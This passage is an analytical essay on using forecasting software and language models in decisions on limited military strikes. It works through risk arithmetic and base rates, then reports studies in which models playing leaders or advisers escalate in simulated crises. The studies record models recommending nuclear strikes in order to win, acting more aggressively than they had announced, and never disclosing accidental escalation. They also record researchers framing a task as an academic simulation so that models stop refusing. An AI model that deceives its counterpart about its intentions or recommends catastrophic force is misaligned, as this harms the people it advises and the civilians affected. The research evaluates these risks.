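In the depot example, the cabinet heard that a serious reprisal was unlikely. Ministers also need to know how much the strike would change the danger of war, which is the probability of war if they strike minus the probability if they do not. They cannot get this from the chance of a reprisal, because a reprisal may fall well short of war, and war might come even if the government did nothing. If the probability of war is 6 per cent with the strike and 4 per cent without it, the strike adds only two percentage points. A strike can also reduce the danger. If the militia would otherwise go on killing soldiers until the government invaded, destroying its drones could make a large-scale war less likely.

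No one observes both figures for the same crisis, because the government either strikes or does not. A system has to estimate the missing figure from comparable cases or from assumptions about what the adversary would have done. "No strike" also covers several options, such as waiting, protesting to the patron state or strengthening the base's air defences, and each carries its own chance of war.

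### A simple rule for weighing the risk

Let p be the added probability of war, C the harm from that war and B the benefit of the strike. Under a simple rule, a state should strike only if B is greater than p times C, or equivalently if p is less than B divided by C. If the harm from a war would be 50 times the benefit of the strike, the state should strike under this rule only if doing so adds less than two percentage points to the probability of war.

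The rule treats the benefit, B, as certain, but it seldom is. If the strike has a 50% chance of achieving its aim, the expected benefit halves and the limit drops to one percentage point. A strike that passes the test may still be a poor choice, because a protest to the patron might achieve most of the benefit with almost no risk. The rule also assumes that a large enough benefit can justify any risk of war, which contradicts Brunstetter's presumption against escalation.

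C is harder to estimate, because wars differ enormously in size. According to a summary by the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that a small war is as likely as ever to become a very big one. He calculated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance of a war in the next hundred years whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of the world's population, which today is over 80 million people. If the wars are independent and equally dangerous, each has a slightly under 0.3 per cent chance of growing that large. Multiplying that chance by 80 million gives more than 200,000 expected deaths per war, which a planner who pictures a typical war will leave out of C. A war with a militia's patron may be less likely than most to grow that large, but the planner would need to justify that assumption.

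Software can help estimate p much more readily than the other two terms. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, uses a weather forecast to distinguish prediction from judgement. A system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Similarly, a forecast of war cannot determine how many foreign civilians' lives destroying a depot is worth.

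Despite its faults, the rule makes officials state their assumptions. Deeks and colleagues point out that health services routinely compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed cases, and they doubt that senior political and military officials do anything so detailed before using force. For a limited strike, the equivalent would be to estimate the damage from holding back, from striking unnecessarily and from the enemy's response.

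### What a warning is worth when wars are rare

Suppose, for illustration, that governments consider 1,000 limited strikes, and that 30 of them would cause a war that would not otherwise happen. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in comparable cases, is 3 per cent. A warning model flags 80 per cent of the 30 dangerous strikes, which is 24. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 970, which is 97. Of its 121 warnings, 24 are right, or about 20 per cent. A minister who has heard that the model "catches 80 per cent of escalating cases" may well think that a flagged strike has an 80 per cent chance of causing a war.

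Most of the warnings are false, but ignoring them would be equally wrong, because a warning raises the estimated risk from 3 per cent to 20 per cent. If C is 50 times B, that is ten times the limit. The absence of a warning lowers the estimate to about 0.7 per cent, since six of the 879 strikes that the model leaves unflagged would cause a war.

Without the model, each of the 1,000 strikes carries a 3 per cent risk, so the rule forbids them all. With the model, the rule permits the 879 unflagged strikes, and if governments carry them all out, six wars follow. Under the rule, this is a large gain, because the strikes' benefits total 879 times B and the harm from the wars totals 300 times B. But someone who gives special weight to avoiding war will see that relying on a fairly good warning system has led to six wars.

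Small errors in the estimate also matter. Suppose the system puts the added risk at 1 per cent when it is really 3 per cent. The expected harm from war then appears to be half of B, so the rule permits a strike that it should forbid, because the true figure is one and a half times B. Someone giving a spoken briefing would probably describe both risks as "very unlikely".

It would take many strikes to reveal the mistake. Thirty-six strikes have about a 70 per cent chance of causing no war if each carries a 1 per cent risk, and about a 33 per cent chance if each carries a 3 per cent risk. Thirty-six strikes without a war would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

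### How small risks accumulate

The risk of war accumulates when a government strikes repeatedly. If each strike independently carries a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, twelve strikes carry about a 31 per cent chance of at least one war. Suppose better forecasts then allow the government to screen out the riskiest proposals, so that each remaining strike carries only a 2 per cent risk. The total risk from twelve strikes falls to about 22 per cent. But if the lower risk encourages the government to strike more often, the total returns to roughly its original level by about the eighteenth strike and reaches about 52 per cent by the thirty-sixth.

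It is unclear whether better forecasts would encourage more strikes. They might prevent some by showing ministers dangers they had overlooked, but there is some reason to expect more, because an official who wants a strike can cite a low estimate of the escalation risk in its favour. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the related prediction that military automation may lead to human suffering in chronic limited conflicts that few people notice.

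Treating the strikes' risks as independent is convenient but often wrong. An adversary may have privately decided never to fight over such strikes, in which case all thirty-six are safe, or to fight at the next one, in which case the first starts a war. When a single decision covers all the strikes like this, the chance of at least one war is lower than the formula gives. But each strike may also use up some of the adversary's patience, so that the tenth is more dangerous than the first and a calculation from the first strike's risk gives too low a total. A system that scores each strike separately would miss both effects.

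A cabinet could deal with part of the problem by limiting the risk of war it accepts over a year as well as from each strike. If it would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of war in a year, it could order five strikes at 2 per cent each, but would have to justify a sixth separately.

### What past strikes and disputes show

The thirty-six US operations mentioned earlier come from Micah Zenko's book on limited uses of force after the Cold War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Discrete U.S. Military Operations Have Been Ineffective* reports that they achieved just over half of their military objectives and less than 6 per cent of their political ones. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Between Threats and War*, a review of the book, reports that more than half of the operations met all their military objectives, but only two met all their political ones.

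Suppose that B is the value of complete political success, that C is 50 times as large, and that a strike succeeds as often as those Zenko studied. The permitted added risk then falls from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. That limit is too strict, because partial success and the destruction of a weapons store also have value. But the calculation shows how misleading it would be to estimate B with a system that predicts only whether the missile will destroy the building.

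The strikes of August 1998 show how hard it would be to turn such operations into training data. After al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies in Africa, President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and a training camp in Afghanistan. The missiles destroyed the plant, which turned out to have only a tenuous connection with Osama bin Laden. Bin Laden survived because his travel plans had changed. Zenko judged the operation a partial military success and a political failure, since the attack on the camp strengthened the bond between al-Qaeda and its Taliban hosts. Whether a model learned that the operation escalated could depend on how far ahead the person labelling it looked. Someone who looked one year ahead would probably record no escalation, but over five years they would have to decide whether the strikes contributed to the attacks of 11 September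 2001 and the American invasion of Afghanistan.

Confrontations between states provide many more cases. Researchers led by the University of Alabama have catalogued threats, displays and uses of force between states from 1816 to 2014. *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data (2023)* reports about 1,900 confrontations, of which 80 to 90, or 4 to 5 per cent, led to wars with more than 1,000 military deaths. This is close to the illustrative 3 per cent used above.

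The resemblance is partly luck. The 1,900 confrontations include some that never went beyond a threat, and the average combines periods with very different rates. The figure is also the probability of war given a confrontation, not the amount by which a strike raises the probability of war. The depot strike might not appear in the data at all. The International Conflict Data Project's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* explains that the researchers keep a separate list of cases in which a state pursues rebels across a border and the neighbour only protests.

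The project advises against addressing this by looking only at disputes in which soldiers died, because deaths are a poor guide to how serious a dispute was. It codes the Cuban missile crisis as having no military deaths, although the crisis could have become a nuclear war. More than 270 confrontations had between one and 25 deaths, and the vast majority were much less dangerous. In 1965 a stray herd of sheep led to a clash between Syrian and Turkish forces that killed two Turks. In 1931 Bulgarian soldiers shot dead a Greek soldier who had crossed the border to tell them about some wandering mules. A model that treated deaths as a sign of danger would rank the 1931 shooting above the Cuban missile crisis.

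Missing records can do more damage than badly chosen categories. In the older dataset that scholars have long used, more than 10 per cent of disputes have no figure for deaths. The Alabama researchers looked up these cases and found that eleven were wars. Deleting incomplete rows, a routine step in preparing data, would remove those eleven wars out of fewer than a hundred altogether.

Recorded outcomes are no more reliable. The latest batch of the older data, which its compilers took from news stories, records victories about a quarter as often as earlier batches, according to the International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023). A model could treat this change in method as a change in how conflicts end. The project is criticising a rival, so its tone calls for some caution, but its examples are specific enough to check. Gibler and Miller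 (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, say that such gaps had prevented researchers from analysing escalation properly.

### How accurate conflict forecasts have been

Forecasting that violence will continue is much easier than forecasting that it will begin. *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks (2019)* describes a model trained on past conflict events to class each location as at war or at peace, with 40 events a year as the dividing line. It was right in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, but its average accuracy was only a little over 55 per cent for locations that had newly changed from one state to the other. Most of its overall accuracy evidently came from predicting that violent places would stay violent and quiet ones quiet. Raven Sentry, which was roughly 70 per cent accurate, also had an easier task because the Taliban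 were already fighting. Forecasting the militia's next drone attack is similar, whereas forecasting a first war with its patron means predicting the start of a conflict.

There is less research on conflict between states. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling? (2016)* called violent international conflict "notoriously hard to predict" and found that few scholars had tried, because most wanted to explain wars. *Triangulating War (2018)* describes a model fitted to the years 1816 to 1990 and tested on fatal disputes between states from 1991 to 2001. The model did well on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks cases that turned violent above cases that did not. The paper warns that this measure overstates performance when violence is rare, because peace is fairly easy to predict. Simple accuracy is even more misleading, since in the worked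 example a program that always answered "no war" would be right 97 per cent of the time and would never give a warning. Better measures are the share of warnings that were right and the share of wars that the model predicted.

These studies are old, and language models have since changed forecasting. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena (2026)* collects 2024 results from ForecastBench, a test built on questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*,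 a paper by the developers of a later system, reports that the system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know? (2025)* is less favourable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on 300 prediction-market questions, while the paper puts superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The model's larger weakness was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, and stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between models and the best human forecasters may now be small or gone.

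But these were tests of general forecasting, and a good score on them is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare wars. If the true rate is 3 per cent, a forecaster who always says 3 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, and one who always says 1 per cent has an expected score of 0.0295. The difference between those two forecasts decided whether the strike was permissible in the earlier example, but it changes the expected score by only 0.0004.

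The closest test to the cabinet's question comes from the war with Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, after the models' training had ended. They gave the models only the news available at each moment and asked 42 questions in total, whose answers could later be checked. The models often reasoned well about incentives and deterrence, and some anticipated escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among many actors, which matters most for escalation.

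Early on, the models also tended to expect rapid containment, but as news arrived they moved towards expecting a longer and more entrenched conflict. A leader who consulted them at the start would have received the more optimistic view when it could do the most harm. Li and colleagues present the work as a study of reasoning rather than a forecasting benchmark, and one war cannot show how often such optimism is wrong.

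### Why more data may not be enough

Even the basic dynamics of escalation are unsettled. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars (2025)* treats as an open question how likely an existing conflict is to intensify over the next year. Deeks and colleagues are unsure whether there is enough accurate historical data to build predictive algorithms, partly because old records are often not electronic. They also quote a more hopeful US Department of Defense report, according to which early-warning systems might soon be achievable because large datasets were increasingly abundant. Digitising old records would help, but it would not increase the number of wars to learn from, and much of the newer data describes peacetime.

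The record of past strikes is also a biased sample, because governments tend to carry out the strikes they expect to stay limited. In 2002 the United States considered attacking an extremist group near Khurmal, in Iraq, and decided against it. The escalation rate among strikes that went ahead provides little evidence about strikes like that one. If ministers now accept a model's estimate that some of the strikes they would once have rejected are safe, they will be relying on the model in the cases where there is the least evidence to support it. Similarly, a cabinet that heeds a warning and holds back never learns whether it was a false alarm, so the model's rate of false alarms becomes very hard to measure once people start to trust it.

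Escalation is also harder to predict than a storm because adversaries respond to forecasts. If the patron state learns that troop movements raise the software's estimate of the risk, it can move troops to frighten the cabinet out of a strike, or hide them until after the strike. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* adds an argument from bargaining theory. War is destructive and expensive, so two sides that agreed about their relative power and interests would usually prefer a deal. When a war breaks out, at least one of them has probably misjudged the other. Wars therefore tend to happen when well-informed people are wrong, and software that relies on the same information may be wrong in the same cases.

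The article partly supports Renic's imagined critic. It observes that military information systems work well when organisations have settled procedures for stable problems, and that the two sides' mutual constraints matter more in limited wars. Two states that have exchanged a dozen restrained strikes may well have settled into a pattern that a model can learn. But ministers want to know when an exchange will escalate, and because escalation breaks the pattern, the model would predict it less dependably than it would predict another restrained exchange.

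### Renic's objection and the human record

The first of Renic's two objections to optimised prediction concerns its answers. Past wars may be a poor guide to the next one because military success has no common scale. Success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land it has lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each definition gives a different probability. One well-known index ranks 145 armed forces partly on things analysts can count, such as weapons and money, but will, comradeship and luck are much harder to count. On escalation, Renic cites Clausewitz's view that an act of force has "no logical limit" because each side keeps responding to the other.

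Renic's deeper objection is that relying on prediction can keep political leaders from asking the questions they ought to ask. During the Vietnam War, American officials relied on statistics that were often wrong or irrelevant, above all the count of enemy dead, and neglected Vietnamese history and culture. Renic thinks that if the software had existed in 2011, it would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory in Libya, but leaders would still have failed to ask what would happen afterwards. The country fell apart politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. He fears that automating part of the decision will lead people to treat moral and political questions, such as what counts as a just peace and how much to sacrifice for it, as technical ones.

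Vietnam shows that a focus on numbers can crowd out political thought, but this happened without AI, and officials chose which numbers to collect. In the Libyan case, the mistake was asking too narrow a question. Somebody could have asked a forecaster whether the country would have a single functioning government five years later. Renic could reply that software makes narrow questions more tempting because it answers them quickly and to a decimal place. That is plausible, especially since some people readily defer to a stated probability, but he offers no direct evidence that AI affects leaders this way.

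The obvious reply to Renic is that AI should be compared with the people who now make these forecasts. Renic himself supplies much of the evidence for this reply when he writes that belligerents throughout history have overestimated their chance of victory and underestimated their losses. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, but three years later Russia had still not achieved its military and political objectives. If software made such errors even slightly less often, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

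The Ukrainian case gives this reply only weak support. A model that relied on troops, equipment and budgets would probably have favoured Russia too, so replacing the experts might have changed nothing. Success on one question also does not guarantee success on another. Rhombus Power correctly predicted that Russia would invade, but its prediction did not show how the war would go. Under the principle of a reasonable prospect of success, a Ukrainian government that accepted the experts' mistaken forecast would have had a moral reason not to resist. Renic thinks it is too early for a final verdict on Ukraine's choices.

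The same case also counts against Renic. A more accurate forecast in Moscow might have prevented the invasion, or at least removed one of the reasons for it. Political wisdom includes knowing when a plan will fail, so a machine that predicted the failure would support that wisdom. The reply to Renic is therefore right in principle that leaders should listen to the more accurate forecaster, whether human or not. Nobody has yet published a test that scores experienced officials and software on the same proposed strikes, so it is unknown which forecasts better.

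Governments can also combine language models' forecasts with existing ones. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four language models with existing forecasts from prediction markets, groups of forecasters and statistical models on 4,974 questions. After calibration, the best language model by itself had a Brier loss about 25 per cent higher than the existing forecasts. Combining the two still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35 per cent, because the language models sometimes disagreed with those forecasts in ways that corrected errors. The language models were fairly small and could not search for information, and most of the questions were unrelated to war.

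The language models contributed more where fewer people had taken part in the existing forecast. They might contribute even more for a secret strike, which perhaps a dozen analysts know about, but no one has tested this. The models' contribution also fell by about half when they saw the existing forecast before making their own. If people behave the same way, analysts should record their estimate of escalation before they see the machine's. Ministers could likewise write down what the strike is meant to achieve, and what would count as failure, before anyone shows them a probability. This might take an hour, and it would use some of the slack that Renic wants governments to keep.

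## What language models choose in simulated crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can go beyond forecasting escalation and recommend what ministers should do, including whether a strike is worth the risk. Since 2024, researchers have studied such recommendations by putting models into simulated crises and recording their choices.

### How the experiments work

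The researcher gives the model a role, usually as a national leader or a leader's adviser, and a briefing on the country's forces, aims and rivals. The model then picks from a menu of actions, which might range from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war. Some experiments stop after this choice. In others, a program works out the consequences and reports them to every player, and the players choose again, so the crisis develops over many turns.

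Researchers usually score each action so that they can compare crises. In the best-known early design, an offer of peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so thirty offers of talks offset one nuclear attack. A model's average score can therefore rise because it was slightly more aggressive throughout or because it took one extreme action.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) introduced that design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design, reports that one model controlled all eight nations in a 14-day simulation and chose from 27 actions. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and sudden escalations followed no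 predictable pattern. The most aggressive model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kinds of answers they prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but they occurred with most of the models.

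In the same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, adapted the Rivera design to study legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

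### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed study since then, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

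On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved simultaneously. The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, while Payne kept a hidden score for each, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Limited air strikes scored 60 and a public hint that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, while a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450 and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

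| Model | Reached 125 or more | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's games, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The wins exclude that game. Payne labels the 450 column "tactical use", but the column overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats. A model that threatened cities without firing anything therefore counts as having passed 450. His finding that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games has the same problem. A game also counts if a model made such a choice only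 once in up to 40 turns, so these rates do not show how likely a model is to make that choice on any given turn.

The models were very willing to escalate. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they chose, returning all forces to where they had started, accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Threats did not work well. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

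The models differed in how often their actions matched their announcements. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. GPT-5.2 did what it had announced about three-quarters of the time, and otherwise more often did less than it had announced, rather than more. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Some of this may come from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne responds that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role.

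### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended apart from a general 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory won. Claude's win rate fell from 100 per cent in the open-ended games to 33 per cent in the deadline games, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level also rose, from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It reached 450 in every deadline game but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games.

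In one game with a deadline, two states competed for a mining concession that would go entirely to whichever controlled more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that training with human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, but he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

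The deadline may not explain the whole difference between the two groups of games, because their stories also differed. In the open-ended games, the leaders worried about allies or about a rising rival. In one deadline scenario, the leader read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mining scenario is the best evidence for his interpretation, because nobody's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games. But the winner still took everything in that scenario, and two games are a very small sample.

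A deadline on a crisis also differs from a time limit on a strike. Payne's deadline ends the contest, so a player who is behind at that moment has lost for good and has nothing to gain from restraint. A limited strike ends after a night, but the relationship with the adversary continues, and a government disappointed with the result can negotiate, strengthen its defences or try again. In this respect, the strike resembles the open-ended games, where there was nearly always another turn. GPT-5.2's behaviour therefore doesn't show that keeping an operation short makes a model's advice more aggressive.

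Real crises sometimes have deadlines of the first kind. An ultimatum may expire, or a rival may be days from finishing a weapon. A strike can also impose one on the other side, if its leaders think they must use their missiles before they lose them. More often, ministers face a closing opportunity, such as a target who will leave a building by morning. Missing it may be a setback, but it seldom means final defeat. Someone writing a prompt for a model could easily blur the two by calling a passing opportunity the last chance.

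### Escalation by accident

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. The model was told that the escalation was accidental, but its opponent was shown only the action. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

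Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from this rule. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. The program raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy attack. That game had a 15-turn limit, so a last-minute gamble does not explain the choice.

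GPT-5.2's restraint at the top of the ladder was less safe than it looks, because only one step lies above 950 and any accident at that level meant all-out war. Under Payne's rules, a final warning therefore carried at least a 5 per cent risk of the war it was supposed to prevent. A government that orders a limited strike takes a similar kind of risk if its missile might hit the wrong building.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. The models also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. That criticism is a little harsh, because accidents were fairly rare and opponents such as Claude often deliberately went further than they had announced, so assuming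 intent was often the better guess. The failure to disclose accidents matters more for real operations. A government whose strike has gone wrong may need to tell the adversary so within hours, and an adviser that never suggested this would omit one of the few ways to stop a reprisal.

### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a leader determines the decision because its choice takes effect at once, while a model that advises a leader would normally only inform or shape the decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, so a model would probably influence a decision to use nuclear weapons through advice. The same is likely true of a limited strike.

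*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests what models recommend in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was seeking advice, and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

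The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent, which weakens the claim that language models always push towards force.

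A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from the method, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows considerable randomness. Even so, a single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually recommends.

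The country mattered more than the added pressure. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. However, an earlier test led by Jensen, described by Elbaum and Panter, covered foreign policy more widely and found models most aggressive when they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom. The two tests measured different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model favours the same countries in every kind of decision.

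### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also casts models as advisers, but under much more extreme rules. Two fictional nations compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. After nine fixed rounds of rising pressure, the model makes one choice on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is a limited strike and 10 is a nuclear launch. A launch eliminates the opponent and wins the game, and the opponent cannot retaliate. The prompt includes the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN" and does not mention civilians or morality.

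Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. In one situation, the model's side has 55 per cent of the resource and its opponent has 10 per cent. Under the rules, full-scale conventional war (level 8) would guarantee victory, so a nuclear launch is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When its side was losing badly, the rates in the two languages were close, at 97 and 90 per cent.

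The two other Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was already winning, its launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent in Japanese, but it launched in every French and Portuguese run. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the prompt, and suggests that Japanese is associated with the human suffering nuclear weapons cause. The Japanese answers mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths more often, but this does not prove the explanation.

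In the same test, the original English prompt, which gave no instruction about reasoning, produced launches in 40 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to do all the analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, although the instruction contained nothing about the crisis. Reasoning in Japanese brought the rate back to about 40 per cent. A government that tested a model with one prompt and used it with a slightly different one could be badly misled about how the model would behave.

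### Reducing escalation

Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a small model, Mistral-7B, in a simplified version of the Rivera design. They expected the model to escalate readily because its developers had done little to make its answers safe. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33.

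They then left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write how it would balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced it by 28 per cent, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57 per cent. With that last prompt, there were no nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten simulations under the original prompt. Scores still rose over the 14 days, but by the last day they were about 40 per cent lower than without the changes.

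Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use caused some of the alarming behaviour, and the remedies are free. But they tested only one model, with ten simulations per treatment, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model could lower its escalation score by giving in to every demand. Low temperature is also a limited remedy, because it makes a model repeat its most probable answer, which may be to attack.

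Whether prompts reduce escalation also depends on who writes them. A planner who worries about war can ask the model to consider de-escalation, while one who wants a strike can ask how to restore deterrence before it is too late. Both would receive a fluent recommendation, and ministers who saw only the recommendation would not know what the planner had asked.

### How far to trust the simulations

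Critics have good reasons to doubt that these choices predict anything about real crises. The models were playing games, and some were told so. Touchent called the task an academic simulation because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. That framing removed a safeguard that a real user might encounter. Touchent replies, correctly, that researchers generally test models in wargames of this kind, but this does not show that the results carry over to real advice.

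Nothing real was at stake either. In one answer, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch partly because the rules gave it "no modeled cost". Lamparth's comparison is useful because experts in a wargame also know that nobody will die, so the absence of real consequences does not by itself explain why models were more aggressive than people. More recently, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives six models and a group of business students the same briefings and options, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models in a fictional dispute over Greenland with the record of real crises since 1945. Payne, Jensen and Touchent did not have people play the same scenarios as the models, so their rates do not show whether models are more aggressive than human decision-makers.

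The rules for winning are a more serious problem. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a threat to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. A restrained player was therefore likely to lose, and GPT-5.2's failure to win any open-ended game against a rival reflects the scoring as much as its judgement. Payne argues that the rules cannot explain everything, because different models behaved very differently under them. That is a good defence of comparisons between models, but not of estimates of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

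All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour depended heavily on their design. It reached at least 450 in every one of Payne's deadline games and launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The gap is too large to be explained by Payne counting games while the other two count single answers. The model's role does not explain it either, since it was an adviser in both Touchent's study and Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. The most likely explanation is that Touchent told it to win and attached no penalty to a launch, while Jensen and colleagues described a situation and asked for a recommendation.

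Finally, the models keep changing. Touchent and Jensen's team tested some newer models than Payne did, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers have since released successors to these as well. A new model may be more or less cautious, and we can't tell which from the published rates. From 2024 to 2026, researchers found that several generations of models were sensitive to wording and circumstances, so agencies should expect the same of the next one until tests show otherwise.

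### Advice on a limited strike

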